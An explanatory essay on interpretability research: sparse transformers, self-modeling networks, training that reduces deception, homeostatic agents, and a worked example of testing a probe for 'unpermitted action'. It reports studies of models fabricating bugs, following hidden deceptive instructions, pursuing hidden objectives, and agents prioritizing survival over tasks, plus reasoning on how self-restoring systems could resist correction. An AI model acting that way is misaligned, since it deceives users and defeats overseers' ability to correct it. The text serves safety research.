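A network with fewer connections gives a reader less to trace. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, the procedure keeps only the largest weights in each matrix, whatever their sign. If a row of four weights may keep two, for example:

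(0.9, −0.05, 0.02, −0.7) becomes (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7)

Training begins with all the weights allowed to be nonzero, and that number shrinks until, in the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is left. The optimizer still computes updates for the zeroed weights, so a connection can return if it becomes useful enough.

The researchers devised 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it while every other part of the network was held at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense (ordinary) model that predicted text equally well. Deleting the parts in a circuit made the model much worse at the task, so the network wasn't doing the same job elsewhere.

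The quotation-mark circuit needs only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

A circuit for nested lists provided a better test, because it let the researchers predict a mistake. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. Two open brackets give an average of 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.01 over 200. The model should therefore close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests they use a similar method.

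Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is both more capable and easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They doubt that sparse models will ever match the best dense ones. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also did other things.

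As a partial workaround, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that convert the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed how the sparse model represented the type of quotation mark and applied that change to the dense model through a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. Bridges are fitted, much like sparse autoencoders, so they need the same controls.

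Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, went down to single weights. They deleted a weight, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied, and separately only where it didn't:

score = the smaller of (share of damage repaired where the rule applies) and (1 − share repaired elsewhere)

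A rule that repairs 90% of the damage where it applies and 20% elsewhere scores 0.8. To pass, a rule had to score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of all tokens, a limit that excluded rules like "always".

| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on the original text | Weights that passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
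| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, so they give the fairest comparison. The sparse model did more than six times as well as the dense one on new text but less than twice as well on the original text, so testing only on the original text would have hidden most of the difference. Some of the gap may come from measurement, since deleting one weight from a dense model usually changes so little that the effect can be hard to distinguish from noise. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the stricter test.

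Sparsity makes the organization easier to read but not self-maintaining. The quota on connections applies only during training, so later fine-tuning without it could bring the missing connections back.

### Training a network to predict itself

Another approach gives a network a second task, which is to predict its own activations. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, did this with small networks that recognized digits, classified photographs or judged whether film reviews were positive. Training reduced a combined error:

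total error = *w*₁ × classification error + *w*₂ × average of (predicted activation − actual activation)²

Training can reduce the second part by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict. Premakumar and colleagues expected easier-to-predict activations to simplify the network. In all three tasks, the final layer's weights clustered more closely around zero, and an estimate of how many parameters the network effectively uses fell. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or dropped slightly, though it rose a little on the film reviews. The smallest digit networks failed to learn their main task when self-prediction had too much weight.

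It isn't clear how much this has to do with self-knowledge. In the digit networks, the layer that makes the prediction receives the activations it has to predict, so it could succeed by copying them. Training can also reduce the error by shrinking both the activations and the predictions. If an activation is 2 and the prediction is 1, the squared error is 1. If both shrink tenfold, the error falls to 0.01, although the prediction is still half the true value. Comparing these networks with ones penalized for large activations instead would show whether prediction adds anything. A network that uses fewer parameters also isn't necessarily one that a person can understand.

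In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), Farrell, Ziman and Graziano came closer to testing readability, with another network as the reader. They trained some image classifiers to predict their own attention. A second network then had to distinguish real records of a classifier's attention from scrambled ones, and it did better when the classifier had learned to predict its own attention. But the records weren't quite comparable, because the researchers saved the self-predicting classifiers' attention after an extra component had adjusted it. This adjustment may have created the more recognizable pattern.

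A network can also learn about itself by experiment. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) describes a network that ablates its own parts, singly and in pairs, and learns to predict the effects of ablations it hasn't tried. Pairs matter because removing only one of two redundant parts may have little effect. When the number of paired ablations rose from 4 to 56, the average prediction error fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148. In a control that shuffled the effects among the ablations, the error was about five times as high as when they were matched correctly.

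The network learned which of its parts were redundant, but did not reliably learn which ones worked only in combination. Using the learned model to choose changes was not significantly better than directly using a record of past ablations. On a harder image task, a related method made networks no more robust than a direct search for repairs with the same budget did.

Language models may be able to explain themselves better than other models can explain them. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a model trained to explain its own features and predict the effects of interventions did so better than other models trained to explain it, including more capable ones. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes this kind of advantage to architecture, because a model already works in its own representational format while another model has to learn it. Whatever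 the cause, an auditor could use these explanations but would still need to check them.

### Installing concepts on purpose

These methods simplify a network without choosing what it represents. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces counterfactual reflection training, which aims to put particular concepts into the J-space. If a model reasons silently with representations of things it could say, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it reasons in that situation, even when nobody asks it to comment.

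The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 begin ten thousand tasks and cut each transcript off at a random turn. Some transcripts ended after the model had done something wrong, and others ended before it had an opportunity to. The researchers then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce good answers for training, they gave Haiku twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and asked it to apply the relevant ones in its own words. They removed the principles from the final examples and trained Haiku only on the answers, not on the actions before them.

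During testing, nobody asked the model to reflect. In one test, it had to write a brief progress report based on transcripts, 27 in all, in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and secretly created one. The other test used 100 role-play scenarios with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, such as by exaggerating legal risks to win a larger fee. A separate model graded the answers from 0 (openly admitting the fabrication or disclosing the hidden instruction) to 1 (the most dishonest response).

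After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-space before the model had written anything. The researchers ablated the lens vectors for these words in both the original and the trained model.

| Test | Original | Trained | Original, words ablated | Trained, words ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

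On invented bugs, ablation almost entirely reversed the improvement, reducing the trained model's advantage from 0.18 to 0.03. On hidden instructions, it reduced the advantage only from 0.33 to 0.25, so by this measure about three quarters of the benefit didn't depend on the ablated words. The trained model's own score rose from 0.05 to 0.23, a loss of about half the gain, but ablation also made the original model worse. *Verbalizable Representations* suggests that the remaining benefit may use other words in the J-space or changes that the lens misses.

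This experiment is good evidence that developers can install readable, causally relevant organization. It also passes a harder test than a steering experiment, because the change appears when nobody is editing the activations. But training put the organization in the weights, so it is stored organization, and the experiment doesn't establish whether it would survive further training.

Training a concept into a model can also make it less useful as a warning sign. A safety team that trains a model until "honest" appears in its J-space can no longer treat the word as independent evidence of honesty. The ablations help because they test whether the word still affects behavior. The team would need to repeat them after later training.

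Concepts can become readable without anyone intending it. The same paper applies the lens to a model that, like the altered Haiku, had a hidden objective of exploiting supposed biases in reward models. The lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" as the model began to answer even unrelated questions, such as "What is 17 times 23?" It never showed either word in a version without the hidden objective. The older logit lens detected neither word, so a lasting trace is useful only to someone with a tool that can find it.

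### Something to keep within bounds

Some researchers look to homeostasis as a model for self-maintaining organization. Homeostasis is the regulation that keeps a body's temperature, chemistry and other conditions within the limits of survival. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose machines that must also keep themselves within such limits. They argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as a goal of its own, and that regulating itself could give it something equivalent to feelings.

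In 2022, Man and Damasio tried part of this in software with Hartmut Neven of Google. Their paper, *Need is All You Need*, describes a network that classifies handwritten digits. At regular intervals, the current digit can change the network's learning rate, which sets how large each training step is. Digits from 0 to 4 lower the rate, and digits from 5 to 9 raise it. The network can accept or reject the change, and it decides by trying both learning rates on recent images and choosing the one that gives better accuracy. A network that misreads the digit will try the wrong change, so its mistakes can make it worse at learning.

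The researchers then repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits. With 500 swaps per pass through the data, a network with a constant learning rate fell to near chance, while the self-regulating one kept improving. With no swaps, the constant-rate network did slightly better. The self-regulating network's advantage may have little to do with vulnerability, since it was the only one that could try out a rate before choosing it. The researchers also didn't compare it with standard optimizers that adjust their own step sizes.

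The learning rate is a single number that can be inspected, and it settled at a higher level when labels changed more often. But it tended to stay high after a period of frequent swaps ended, so reading it then as a measure of current conditions would have been a mistake.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) gives simulated agents an energy level to maintain. An agent earns reward by reducing its "drive", which measures how far it is from a desirable state. In the simplest experiment, the drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. One agent has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner who has none.

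Agents concerned only with their own energy rarely shared, and showing them the partner's energy level made no difference. They shared when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to their own. Feeding a hungry partner then reduced the agent's drive by:

0.5 × (3.00 − 0.05) ≈ 1.5

Without the coupling, it did not reduce the drive at all. Anyone can read an agent's energy level in this experiment, because the designers defined it. But the policy that regulates the energy is in an ordinary trained network, and the reward does not make that network easier to read. The same problem would affect *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), which proposes using variables like energy level both as rewards and to control learning.

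OpenLife, the experiment in which language-model agents live on a monthly budget, has more to inspect. The agents saved, waited and changed strategy as money ran short, and they kept files describing how to act. But a background process proposes changes to those files, and an agent can follow or ignore them, so its behavior may not match its files. Masumori and colleagues also cite an earlier simulation in which language-model agents short of resources sometimes put their own survival before their assigned task, and even attacked competitors. A visible budget explains only some of this survival-like behavior.

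### When a correction counts as damage

Self-restoration has an obvious drawback for anyone who needs to correct a system. A process that returns a system to its earlier state may treat a developer's correction as another disturbance. Using the earlier measure of recovery:

remaining correction = original correction × (1 − recovery)

If recovery is 0.9 and a developer reduces a harmful tendency by 10 units, only 1 unit of the reduction remains. A thermostat also works against anyone who tries to cool a room by opening a window, but it is harmless because people can change its setting. Such a system becomes dangerous when it also controls its own setting or can act against the people who would change it.

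How much a self-maintaining system could resist correction depends on what it can affect. A network that restores its activations while its weights stay frozen can resist steering, but developers can still retrain it. An agent that can edit its own instructions, influence its training or deceive its operators could protect much more of its organization. It could do so without feelings if it had learned that people sometimes change or replace it, and that preventing this serves its goals.

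Man and Damasio anticipated the danger. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes them as saying that a machine with feelings would be safe if it also had empathy. The 2022 paper returns to the question ("what could possibly go wrong?") and gives the same answer. Yoshida and Man's results support part of that answer, since the agents helped only when a partner's distress became their own. But an agent that wants its partner to be well fed may still refuse to let the partner change it. It might even resist a correction that it expects to hurt someone it cares about.

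Reading a system's internal organization doesn't require the system to defend its goals. To detect deception across many versions of a model, a safety team needs the model's representation of deception to last, not a tendency to deceive. Developers could try to stabilize the representation while leaving the behavior easy to change. They may not be able to fully separate the two, because a representation that affects behavior is partly defined by that effect. For now, the safest option is to restore readability from outside the model, for example by refitting probes after each update.

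### Testing one claimed structure

Someone who claims to have found lasting organization can combine the tests from earlier sections. Suppose a team believes a coding agent has a direction in its activations that represents "the user has not permitted this action". The team should choose its passing scores before it starts. The results in the table are invented. The probe's percentages are the share of pairs it ranks correctly, where 50% is chance.

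| Step | Invented result | What it can establish about persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a probe and test it on new coding sessions | 94% | Nothing yet |
| Fit the same probe to 20 untrained networks | Best score 71% | Nothing, but training contributed to the result |
| Refit it on new examples | 93%, with a direction close to the first | Nothing, but the result doesn't depend on one sample |
| Ablate the direction | The agent asks permission in 30% of cases, down from 80% | Nothing, but the direction affects behavior |
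| Change the context | 76% on average | Stored organization, in the contexts where the probe still works |
| Fine-tune the model | Old probe 74%, refitted probe 92% | Stored organization that survived this change in the weights |
| Disturb the activations and measure recovery | 0.75, against 0.70 for random directions | Self-restoring organization, if recovery is well above the control |

The untrained networks should keep the trained lookup table. None of the 20 untrained networks does as well as the trained one, so the result just passes the usual 5% threshold. A difference-of-means probe has no random starting point, so refitting it is informative only with new examples. Testing on ten separate samples, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did, would also show how much the score varies.

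The ablation needs a control too. If removing random directions of similar strength leaves the agent asking permission in 78% of cases, the drop to 30% is mostly specific to the claimed direction. If the ablation had changed nothing, the team should have removed likely backups at the same time before concluding that the direction was irrelevant.

The average of 76% after the change of context hides a serious failure:

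sessions in other languages: 93%

long sessions: 91%

sessions in which the user argues that the rules don't apply: 44%

In the last group, the probe does slightly worse than guessing, and those may be the sessions that matter most. The team could add such sessions to its examples and refit the probe. If no single direction works for all three groups, the team should limit its claim to the first two.

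After fine-tuning, the old probe's score fell from 94% to 74%, but a refitted probe scores 92%. The model therefore still separates permitted from forbidden actions almost as well as before, and most of the drop comes from the old probe being outdated. This doesn't show that the network maintained the structure itself, since the new training data may not have disrupted it.

For the last step, the team pushes the activation at layer 20 toward "permitted" and reads the same token at layer 50, with a separate probe fitted there. It measures both deviations as a share of the normal distance between permitted and forbidden actions. If the push moves the reading by 0.8 at layer 20 and 0.2 remains at layer 50, then:

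recovery = 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75

Reading the next token's state instead would exaggerate the recovery, because the network computes much of that state afresh from unchanged text. More importantly, the control pushes in random directions fade almost as much (by 0.70), so most of the recovery is general damping rather than restoration of this particular structure. The team has evidence that the network stores organization, but very little that the organization restores itself.

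None of the seven steps can establish self-producing organization, which a model with frozen weights lacks anyway. The team doesn't need self-producing organization to use the probe in ordinary sessions, refit it after each update, and rely on something else when a user starts arguing about the rules.
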